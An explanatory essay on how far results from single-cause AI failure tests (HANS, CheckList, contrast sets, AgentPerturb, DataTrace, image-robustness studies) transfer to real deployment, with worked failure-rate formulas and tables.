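# Single-cause tests of AI failure and failures in real use

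## What single-cause tests measure and what deployment adds

Researchers evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely by giving them specially written test inputs and counting the failures. Many of these inputs come in versions that differ in only one respect, so when a model does worse on one version, the researcher knows why. In real use, people's messages may contain several difficulties at once, in proportions that no researcher chose. Developers still rely on constructed tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, and buyers rely on them to choose between models, so it matters which results hold once the model is in use.

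*What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit for racial and gender bias, uses the simplest kind of constructed input. Its prompts ask the model for advice, for example on the price of a bicycle someone is selling, and the versions differ mainly in the seller's name. A test of factual accuracy can likewise give the model two versions of a document fetched by a search tool, identical except that one has the right date and the other a wrong one.

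In real use, a tenant with an eviction notice might open a chatbot on a phone. The message has typing errors and omits the date the notice arrived. It comes at the end of a long conversation about something else, and it quotes a web page of doubtful origin on what landlords may do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) lists much the same problems for people who go to court without a lawyer. They omit facts that matter, bury others in a long story, and start from mistaken beliefs about the law. Every legal benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Lou and Shin knew of starts instead with a problem that legal experts have already organized.

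Some of these difficulties are fairly common. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of people's messages to a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries and judged 11% of questions ambiguous because of missing context or misspelling. The share of messages that are both misspelt and short of context also matters, but neither figure gives it.

### Terms

A *cause of failure* is a feature of the input or setting that makes a model more likely to fail. Misspelling can be a cause of failure even if the model handles most misspelt messages correctly. In a *single-cause test*, also called a diagnostic benchmark, researchers construct the inputs so that one cause varies and the rest stay fixed.

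Single-cause tests are older than language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts how labour economists compared résumés that were identical except for the name, and found that those with White-sounding names drew more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Varying exactly one thing takes some care. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a model in the role of hiring manager. One experiment uses popular male and female names, and another uses gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)", so that the name can stay the same while the pronouns change.

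A *natural input* is one that somebody produced while using a system for their own purposes rather than to test it. Causes of failure *co-occur* when two or more are present in the same input. They *interact* if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is *superadditive* if it is larger than that sum and *subadditive* if it is smaller.

*Prevalence* is the share of real interactions in which a given failure occurs. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a newer language model to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between volunteers and ChatGPT. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. That figure is specific to these conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024 and exclude any tagged as adversarial or explicit. The failure rate was considerably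 lower when Potts and Sudhof put a sample of the same requests to 2026 models. They also found that certain failures, such as confident errors and self-contradictions, tend to appear together. This differs from co-occurrence as defined above, which refers to causes rather than outcomes.

### The failure rate in deployment

Sort all the inputs that a deployed system receives by the causes of failure they contain: none, only A, only B, both A and B, and so on. Each input falls into exactly one group. The overall failure rate is then

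**deployment failure rate = Σ P(c) × F(c)**

where the sum runs over every combination of causes c, P(c) is the share of inputs that contain exactly that combination, and F(c) is the probability that the model fails on such an input.

The formula comes from software reliability engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over individual inputs, while *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups inputs of about equal difficulty into classes. Engineers call the set of frequencies P(c) the *operational profile*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define it as the relative frequencies with which inputs occur in actual operation, and conclude that the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable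 for another. In their evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder set, a plain weighted average gives about 87% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, it gives about 59%.

A single-cause test measures F(c) but not P(c), because the researcher decided how many test inputs would contain the cause. It also measures F(c) for only one cause at a time. Ten causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, and a full set of single-cause tests covers only eleven of them, the clean input and each cause alone. Even for those eleven, the measured F(c) is correct only if constructed inputs with a given cause are about as hard as real inputs with that cause.

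Zhao makes the same distinction between testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability, and cites a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in the study each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A system with many discovered faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few.

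Tests drawn from real use can still produce error rates that differ from those in deployment. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI describes a test set of challenging examples from real conversations, built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The company warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic," meaning the conversations and tasks that a deployed system handles. A tester who deliberately picks hard cases can still recover the overall rate by reweighting the results, as Zhao notes, but only if they know how often each case comes up in operation.

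### A worked example

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs with neither cause A nor cause B, 5% of inputs with only A, and 4% of inputs with only B. Suppose also that A and B each appear in 6% of real inputs. Single-cause tests can measure the three failure rates, and a count over real messages can supply the 6%. These numbers are not enough to determine the failure rate in deployment.

If A and B never coincide, 88% of inputs have neither cause and the overall failure rate is 0.88 × 1% + 0.06 × 5% + 0.06 × 4% = 1.42%. If they coincide in 2% of inputs, 90% have neither, 4% have only A and 4% have only B. If their effects add, A contributes 4 percentage points and B contributes 3 on top of the 1% baseline, so the model fails on 8% of inputs that have both, and the overall rate is still 1.42%. The overlap then concentrates the failures in fewer inputs but doesn't change the overall rate, however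 often A and B coincide. But if the model fails on 20% of inputs that have both, the overall rate rises to 1.66%, and it reaches 2.14% if A and B always occur together.

| Share of inputs with both A and B | Overall rate if the model fails on 5% of them | If it fails on 8% | If it fails on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never coincide) | 1.42% | 1.42% | 1.42% |
| 0.36% (coincide by chance) | 1.41% | 1.42% | 1.46% |
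| 2% | 1.36% | 1.42% | 1.66% |
| 6% (always coincide) | 1.24% | 1.42% | 2.14% |

Rearranging the formula shows where the differences come from. Write F₀, F_A, F_B and F_AB for the four failure rates, a and b for the shares of inputs that contain A and B at all, and q for the share that contain both. Then

**rate = F₀ + a(F_A − F₀) + b(F_B − F₀) + q(F_AB − F_A − F_B + F₀)**

Single-cause tests and simple counts supply every term before the last. The last term is the overlap multiplied by the interaction contrast, a quantity epidemiologists use when two risk factors affect the same disease. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula for this contrast, which is −3, 0 and +12 percentage points in the table. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure it for language models, with the sign reversed, in *Individual and Combined Effects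 of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They run each test question in four versions: clean, with one kind of language error, with another kind, and with both.

An interaction between causes has little effect on the overall failure rate unless the causes also cluster. If A and B coincide only by chance, even a 20% failure rate on inputs with both raises the total only from 1.42% to 1.46%. Causes may cluster, since one hurried or inexperienced writer can introduce several difficulties. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) builds its test inputs on that assumption, with profiles such as the "lazy" user who writes informally and also misspells words. A small effect on the total can still be a large one for the people affected, who in this example encounter a failure one time in five.

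Whether two causes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that one can measure an effect as a difference between risks or as a ratio. In the example, A multiplies the failure rate by five and B multiplies it by four, so the 20% failure rate with both is exactly what the ratios predict, and there is no interaction on that scale. When effects are measured as differences, the joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects. Differences matter here because the deployment rate is a sum of failures over inputs.

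The gap between a model's performance in tests and in real use can be hard to divide among its causes. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial in which models identified medical conditions 95% of the time from complete, doctor-written prompts. The figure fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, and to 64% with conversations over several turns. Raman and colleagues therefore attribute 12 points to the patients' wording and 19 to the back-and-forth. They add that this split depends on the order in which the changes are made, as it would if the two causes interacted, and that only the 31-point total does not. When real users had to reach the answer with the model's help, success was 34%. That further 30-point drop comes from what people do with the model's advice after it replies,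 so better test prompts would not reveal it.

### Four findings that may transfer

A finding *transfers* when it holds in deployment. The same test may support four kinds of finding: that a failure exists, what causes it, which of two models is worse, and how often it happens. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that every further inference from a benchmark score needs its own conditions and its own evidence. In practice, some of these four kinds of finding transfer when others do not.

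Showing that a failure occurs at all in deployment requires the least evidence. A test shows that the model can fail in a certain way, and one confirmed case in production traffic shows that it does so in use. Until someone finds such a case, users may never send the kind of input that triggers the failure.

To show that a cause found in a test also operates in deployment, researchers need to compare otherwise similar natural inputs with and without the feature, or the same natural input before and after an edit. An average score is not enough. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about benchmarks generally in *Position*, and call for results on each test question so that researchers can trace behaviour to particular factors. An effect may also keep its direction in deployment but change in size. In the worked example with a 20% joint failure rate, A adds 4 points to the failure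 rate on its own and 16 points when B is already present.

Models can keep the same ranking on new data even when their failure rates change. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into classes. When researchers collected new images using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their order stayed the same. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that rankings of language models will hold when several causes of failure occur at once. Lou and Shin gave three small OpenAI models 100 law-exam questions and found that the models' order changed when they added typos or irrelevant sentences. The sample is small, and the typos, at least one in every four words, are much more frequent than most people's, so the result is a reason to check rankings but doesn't prove that they are unreliable.

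Single-cause tests can rank two models in the wrong order for deployment. Suppose a second model fails on 1% of clean inputs, 6% of inputs with A, 5% with B and 10% with both. It does worse than the first model on each single-cause test, but its deployment failure rate is 1.54% however often A and B occur together. The first model's rate rises with that overlap and exceeds 1.54% once more than 1% of inputs contain both causes. Evidence for a ranking must therefore compare both models on the combinations that users send, but it need not estimate either model's failure rate accurately.

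Estimating the rate itself requires the most information. It takes either accurate values for both P(c) and F(c), or a random sample of production traffic in which a person or, more often, a language model labels the failures. The second method also requires a correction for labeling mistakes.

Researchers disagree about which tests to prioritise. Some favour tests that isolate causes, because a difference in failures is easy to explain only when a single thing has changed. Others favour natural inputs, which contain real combinations of causes in roughly their real proportions. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that WildChat conversations predicted rates of undesirable behaviour in production to within a factor of about three on average. Still others would construct inputs that each combine several causes, because neither single-cause tests nor a plain sample of traffic will show how a model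 behaves on a rare and dangerous combination.

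## The case for testing one cause at a time

Researchers who favour single-cause tests point out that the causes of failure in natural inputs are often *confounded*, meaning that they tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. Suppose a chatbot fails on 9% of misspelt messages and 3% of correctly spelt ones. People who misspell words may also leave out more facts or ask about harder problems, and any of these could account for the 6-point gap. An analyst can try to compare messages that are otherwise alike, but can match them only on features that somebody recorded. A larger sample doesn't necessarily help either. If misspelling and missing context always occurred together, an analyst couldn't separate their effects even with a billion messages.

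In a matched-pair test, a researcher changes one feature of an input and runs the model on both versions. Everything else is the same, so if the model fails more often on the altered versions over many pairs, the change is responsible. Researchers can also construct hundreds of examples of a failure too rare to turn up in a sample of traffic, and run the same examples again on the next model. When an input contains only one known difficulty, the developer knows what to repair if the model fails.

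### Tests that expose shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They suspected that models took a shortcut and answered yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. One of their examples pairs "The actor was paid by the judge" with "The actor paid the judge." The second sentence doesn't follow, but all its words are in the first, so a model that relies on the shortcut gets it wrong.

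This shortcut is hard to detect in ordinary data because it usually works there. In MNLI, the standard collection of sentence pairs for the task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right with a different shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

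The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS it scored at least 95% where the shortcuts work, but only 16%, 4% and 16% where they fail, when guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same whether the shortcuts worked (75%) or failed (77%). General difficulty therefore doesn't explain why BERT's errors were concentrated where the shortcuts fail.

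The diagnosis led to a repair. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS and hardly changed on MNLI. The repair worked less well on sentences that didn't follow the HANS templates. Another team tested the same shortcut using comparisons such as "more nasty than". Accuracy on their short sentences rose from 28% to 73%, but accuracy on their long ones rose only from 26% to 33%.

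CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, extends the idea to a whole range of abilities. It uses three kinds of test:

- simple sentences that each require one ability, such as handling negation;
- edits that should leave the answer alone, such as changing the city in a complaint to an airline;
- edits that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for example, should not make a model rate it as more positive.

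Ribeiro and colleagues' results for negation show how natural data can conceal a weakness. BERT correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% of film-review sentences that contained a negation, and a related model, RoBERTa, 93.9%. The researchers then tested both models on constructed sentences about airlines, with neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff." BERT failed on 74% of these and RoBERTa on 30%. The models probably did better on the film reviews because real reviews contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can get the answer right without understanding the negation. The switch from films to airlines doesn't explain the failures, because both models almost never failed on short airline sentences that stated an opinion without negation.

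CheckList also proved useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours using it with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model. The team already had its own negation tests and years of customer reports, but it still found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) start from existing test items instead of templates, and experts make small edits that change the right answer. One item says that an astronaut followed a normal progression "once she was picked", and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. A model passes only if it answers every version correctly, so a model that ignores the edited word fails. Performance fell by up to 25% on contrast sets for ten datasets. Some edits isolate a cause less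 strictly than the astronaut edit does. In one film review, the experts rewrote several phrases at once to turn a negative verdict into a positive one.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that something is wrong with the model, but a model that passes may still be wrong on similar inputs outside the set. Ribeiro and colleagues give the same caution about their fairness tests.

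### Altering one input to an agent

Isolating a cause is harder with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deal with this by altering only what the agent receives. They alter four targets, each in three ways. The table gives their examples for a coding task, slightly simplified.

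| What they alter | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leave out how long to keep cached data | Add an earlier, unrelated request | Name the wrong code branch |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Keep an obsolete workflow beside the current one | Say to merge before testing |
| Earlier context | Drop the error report needed for diagnosis | Add discussion of another project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
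| Tool descriptions | Hide a required argument | List the same tool under several names | Misspell a tool's name |

One language model writes each edit, and a second rejects it unless only the chosen target has changed, the goal is the same, the task is still solvable and the program still runs. If the edit removes something essential, the agent can still succeed by asking the user for it.

Xu and colleagues ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with twelve altered versions of every task. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 (a relative loss of 21.8%) on APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 (26.4%) on Toolathlon, which covers tasks across many software applications. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request lowered scores far more than any other change. On APEX-Agents, the losses were spread more evenly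 across the changes, and altered procedures caused the largest.

Some of the results would be hard to get from production logs. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent can notice a missing tool and work around it, whereas a false description produces no error message. The comparison used only 19 edits of each kind, on different sets of tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

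Altering a single target can introduce more than one cause. For example, the instructions for redundant edits suggest adding at least 300 words of backstory to a request, which makes it both longer and less relevant, and the results don't show which change did the harm. Xu and colleagues tested each kind of alteration separately and left combinations to future work.

### Injected faults and real incidents

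All this evidence comes from inputs that researchers constructed or edited. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, check transfer more directly. Their agents investigate faults in databases, such as a daily revenue figure that is wrong because an upstream exchange rate is out of date. In most tests, the researchers injected one fault into a working system, so they knew the correct diagnosis. They also collected real incidents for which they could reproduce the system before and after the fix.

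Kwok and colleagues measured the difference between the two sets' distributions of fault types and got 1.0, the largest possible value, which means that no type appeared in both sets. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors that produced no error message. Even so, the three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets. A second comparison, with three newer models and more incidents, gave the same result.

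| Model | Correct diagnoses, injected faults | Correct diagnoses, real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison: 10 real incidents* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Second comparison: 40 real incidents* | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 20% | 0% |

The matching rankings are encouraging but weak evidence. Three models can come in only six orders, so each match had a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. A generally stronger model may also do better on almost any set of faults, whether or not the injected ones resemble the real ones. Kwok and colleagues say that the results don't guarantee rankings in general. The rates clearly did not transfer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 41% to 5%, while GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 69% to 97%.

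The main performance gap in DataTrace also appeared in both sets in the first comparison. Agents often named the right cause without having looked at enough of the evidence, so their accuracy was higher than the share of diagnoses they could support. The gap may not have the same cause in both sets. In the main test with injected faults, all 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with an explicit failure, where the agent could guess the cause from the error. All 105 correct answers in the silent cases had enough support. Since the real incidents were nearly all silent, clues in error messages probably don't explain the gap there. The models and samples differed, so this only gives reason to doubt that the gap has the same cause in both sets.

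Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*. Their 503 test cases come from faults injected into two online shops, each built from about a dozen small connected programs. They acknowledge that such faults are relatively clean and have a single root cause, whereas production failures often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time.

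Selection makes the test cases even cleaner. Cai and colleagues injected many faults and kept only the much smaller number that an expert could trace from beginning to end. In some of the discarded cases, the system absorbed the fault or the fault left too few traces. In others, one fault set off another, as when pressure on the processor unexpectedly caused the system to shut a program down for lack of memory. Such chains of faults are probably common in production, but single-cause tests exclude them.

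DataTrace doesn't settle the matter, because it injects one fault per task, and choosing real incidents with a known, reproducible fix probably favours those with one clear cause. Defenders of single-cause tests can fairly reply that even studying combinations requires such tests, because a researcher has to know what each cause does alone to find out whether two interact.

### Reading a failure correctly

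Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against reading too much into failures on contrived inputs, mainly test sets made up of examples that some model got wrong. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority on questions of judgement. A low score on such a test is therefore almost no evidence of how capable the model is.

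HANS is a milder case because its designers didn't pick sentences by watching models fail, though they did choose sentences on which any model that used the shortcuts would fail. BERT's score of 4% is therefore good evidence that it used a shortcut, but poor evidence of how well it understood English in general. Gardner and colleagues addressed a related problem by keeping models out of the editing process, so that their contrast sets wouldn't reflect the quirks of one model.

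Bowman also objects to citing old failures as if they described current systems. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage badly misled reading-comprehension models. The best model they tested scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the test. A model from 2019 scored 69, but researchers kept citing the original result as a limitation of current systems. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The HANS and CheckList percentages describe models from 2018 and 2019, so by that rule they shouldn't be used to judge today's chatbots.

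### What the view claims about transfer

The claim that a failure exists is the easiest to defend, especially for causes that already appear in users' messages. Missing information, for example, did the most damage on Toolathlon and also made some of the WhatsApp questions described earlier ambiguous.

The clearest advantage of single-cause tests is in identifying causes. Their defenders expect a cause found in matched pairs to have an effect in deployment too, usually in the same direction, though perhaps not with the same strength. A repair that works outside the test is good evidence for this. The HANS repair partly did, and the section on bias describes a fix that carried over from synthetic data.

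The claim about rankings should be more modest, and it depends on what is being ranked. DataTrace ranked models by accuracy, which partly reflects general ability. AgentPerturb ranked them by how much their performance fell when an input changed, and those rankings were almost unrelated across its two benchmarks. Kimi-K3's performance fell by 2.5% on APEX-Agents, the smallest drop of the ten models, but by 28.1% on Toolathlon, which put it in the middle. A developer who wants to know which model handles faulty inputs best should therefore test on tasks close to the intended use.

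A careful defender of single-cause tests makes no claim about the failure rate in deployment, which also depends on how often each combination of causes occurs.

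## The case for testing on natural inputs

Researchers who favour natural inputs first point out that single-cause tests aren't meant to measure how often a model fails in real use. People who write these tests choose inputs that are likely to make a model fail, so the share of failures largely reflects their choices. BERT failed far more often on parts of HANS than on the ordinary MNLI test, but neither result shows how often it failed for people who used it in a product.

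Constructed tests also cover only the failures that someone thought of. In DataTrace, for example, none of the injected fault types appeared among the real incidents. Constructed inputs often look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently, as the section on forecasting explains. The section on bias discusses the complaint that swapped-name prompts are "trick tests".

A random sample of production traffic avoids these problems. Combinations of causes appear in it about as often as they do in real use, including combinations no researcher has imagined.

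### Construct validity and external validity

Critics who call a benchmark invalid may mean that it doesn't measure what its name suggests (it lacks *construct validity*) or that its results don't hold for other inputs, users or settings (they lack *external validity*).

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems, though it discusses both under construct validity. If a mathematics test requires answers in a strict format, a model may answer correctly and still lose the mark. The score then partly measures formatting, which is a problem of construct validity. AIME, an American mathematics competition without calculators, has a different weakness. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so even if the test measures mathematical reasoning fairly, a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

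People often merge construct validity and external validity, partly because an influential theory of testing does so. The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity, which include whether a score generalises across populations, settings and tasks, and whether it predicts external criteria (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) likewise treats successful prediction of real-world performance as evidence of construct validity. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) also follows Messick, but uses the term "external validity" where that is the issue.

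Distinguishing external validity from construct validity is useful because the two problems need different remedies. HANS is a good measure of whether a model relies on word overlap, but improving its sentences wouldn't reveal how often that shortcut causes errors in use. Natural inputs help mainly with external validity. They don't ensure construct validity, since a grader that mistakes long answers for correct ones will mislabel real conversations as well as invented ones. They don't fully ensure external validity either, because the outcome also depends on how people use the model's answers, as in the medical trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed.

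### How realistic are published benchmarks?

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark measured, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

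Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The other categories overlap, because a benchmark can contain several kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Read an invented conversation and say what each participant believes | 40.7% (28.5% used nothing else) |
| Partly real | Carry out real people's shopping requests on a mock website | 32.3% |
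| Representative | Answer exam-style science questions | 36.9% |

These judgements are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out most tests that AI companies build for themselves.

Even a benchmark that tests a real task may not use natural inputs. Bean and colleagues' example of a complete real-world task, turning a plain-language question into a database query, comes from Dr.Spider, a diagnostic benchmark whose creators altered existing questions and databases to test robustness. The share of benchmarks with natural inputs may therefore be even smaller than the share with real tasks.

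The review shows that realistic tasks are uncommon, but not that the other benchmarks give misleading results. Few researchers have checked. Reviewers recorded a comparison with results from a more realistic setting for only 23 benchmarks, about 5%, and judged another 119 to be realistic already. (The paper's figure of 31.2% for such comparisons appears to combine the two groups.)

### A precedent from image recognition

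The best-known direct check of transfer concerns image classifiers. Researchers had spent years making these models robust to *synthetic* changes, such as blur, noise or artificial fog added to a photograph. Each of these changes is a single-cause test. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to *natural* ones, where the images are new and unmodified but were collected differently from the originals.

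The study tested 204 models in 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of image corruption and several adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to fool a model. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2 (the repeat of ImageNet described earlier), ObjectNet (household objects in varied positions and settings) and video frames.

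A fair comparison has to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better on the new images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far each model exceeds the score that its standard accuracy predicts:

**effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy expected from the standard score**

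Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy expected from its score on the standard test. The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to 78 models with no special training for robustness. For example, if models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 72% on the new images, a model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of +3 points. If models that score 90% typically score 82%, a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points.

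For the models with robustness training or extra data, Taori and colleagues then correlated effective robustness on natural images with robustness to synthetic changes. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 no linear relationship.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
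| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and a moderate one on the video frames. Most training methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural changes. Training on much more varied data helped most consistently, but the gains were small. In the best case, it narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

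Some apparent gains were also of no practical use. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of sets of nearly identical video frames, versions of one model trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points. But they were 8.5 points less accurate there than the same model without that training. Their accuracy fell less than the trend predicted, but it started much lower.

Rankings by general accuracy did transfer. Among models without robustness training, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Rankings by robustness were much less reliable, as they also were in AgentPerturb.

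### Later evidence

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues challenged the conclusion that results on synthetic tests don't carry over to natural images. They objected that existing natural test sets change the camera, place, date and other factors all at once, so they collected new ones. One contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved performance on synthetic corruptions also improved it on these photographs. Another test set, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of familiar objects. Training on artificially distorted images cut the error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the rate on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8%.

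The same approach failed on photographs of shopfronts. A model trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French ones. The best training method reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%, because a model learns little about French architecture from distorted pictures of American shops.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that the same training helped substantially, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. They had already cautioned that a particular corruption might predict a particular natural change even if the average of many corruptions predicts poorly. A synthetic cause seems most likely to transfer when it closely resembles something in the real data, as artificial blur resembles real blur.

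*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) looks for synthetic tests whose results correlate better with results on natural images. The researchers sorted 40 corruptions, such as blurs and colour distortions, into six categories and built thousands of benchmarks from them. Benchmarks with six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with five natural test sets when the corruptions came from two categories, and 0.72 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions spread evenly over the categories, the average correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. The paper attributes this to natural changes altering many features of an image at once, which makes a broad set of tests more likely to include the relevant ones.

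Laugros and colleagues report much higher correlations than Taori and colleagues, including 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. Much of the difference may come from the measure, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy rather than accuracy beyond what the trend predicts. They also tested far fewer models. A synthetic test may therefore predict fairly well which models will lose accuracy on new data without showing which robustness training is worth using.

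Other research supports the original warning. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, revealed large performance gaps even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks. Taori and colleagues cite a study closer to language models, in which Belinkov and Bisk compared invented and naturally occurring one-word substitutions in text and found limited transfer of robustness between them. All this evidence comes from older models, so it is a reason to check whether robustness transfers in today's chatbots, not an estimate of how much performance they would lose.

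### Natural inputs may not be representative

An input is natural because of where it came from. Researchers can leave every natural input unaltered and still select them in a way that makes the sample unrepresentative.

Although ImageNet-A consists of natural images, the failure rate on it is mostly a product of how they were selected. Its creators downloaded real photographs and kept only those that a particular model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The set was therefore especially hard for models like ResNet-50, and later models improved on it quickly.

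The same reasoning applies to real prompts. OpenAI's set of challenging conversations, described earlier, comes from real use but contains far more hard cases than ordinary traffic. WildChat's conversations weren't selected for difficulty, but its users agreed to share them and may ask for different things than people who would refuse.

Small details in how test images are selected can greatly affect measured accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found statistical biases in how the new images were selected for ImageNetV2. After correcting for these biases, they estimated that accuracy fell by 3.6%, rather than 11% to 14%.

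Random selection from a defined population is the usual safeguard against an unrepresentative sample, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used it for any of their items. Another 12.3% used only data that were easy to obtain.

### The difficulties of natural data

Researchers can rarely get a random sample of production traffic. Conversations with chatbots contain private information, so outside researchers mostly depend on collections such as WildChat. Restrictions can affect less sensitive data too. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of their shopfront images for only 30 days, so they tested just one of their four types of robustness method on those images.

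Natural inputs also don't come with correct answers. A researcher who blurs a labelled photograph of a dog knows it still shows a dog, but somebody has to label a new photograph or work out whether a chatbot's legal advice was right.

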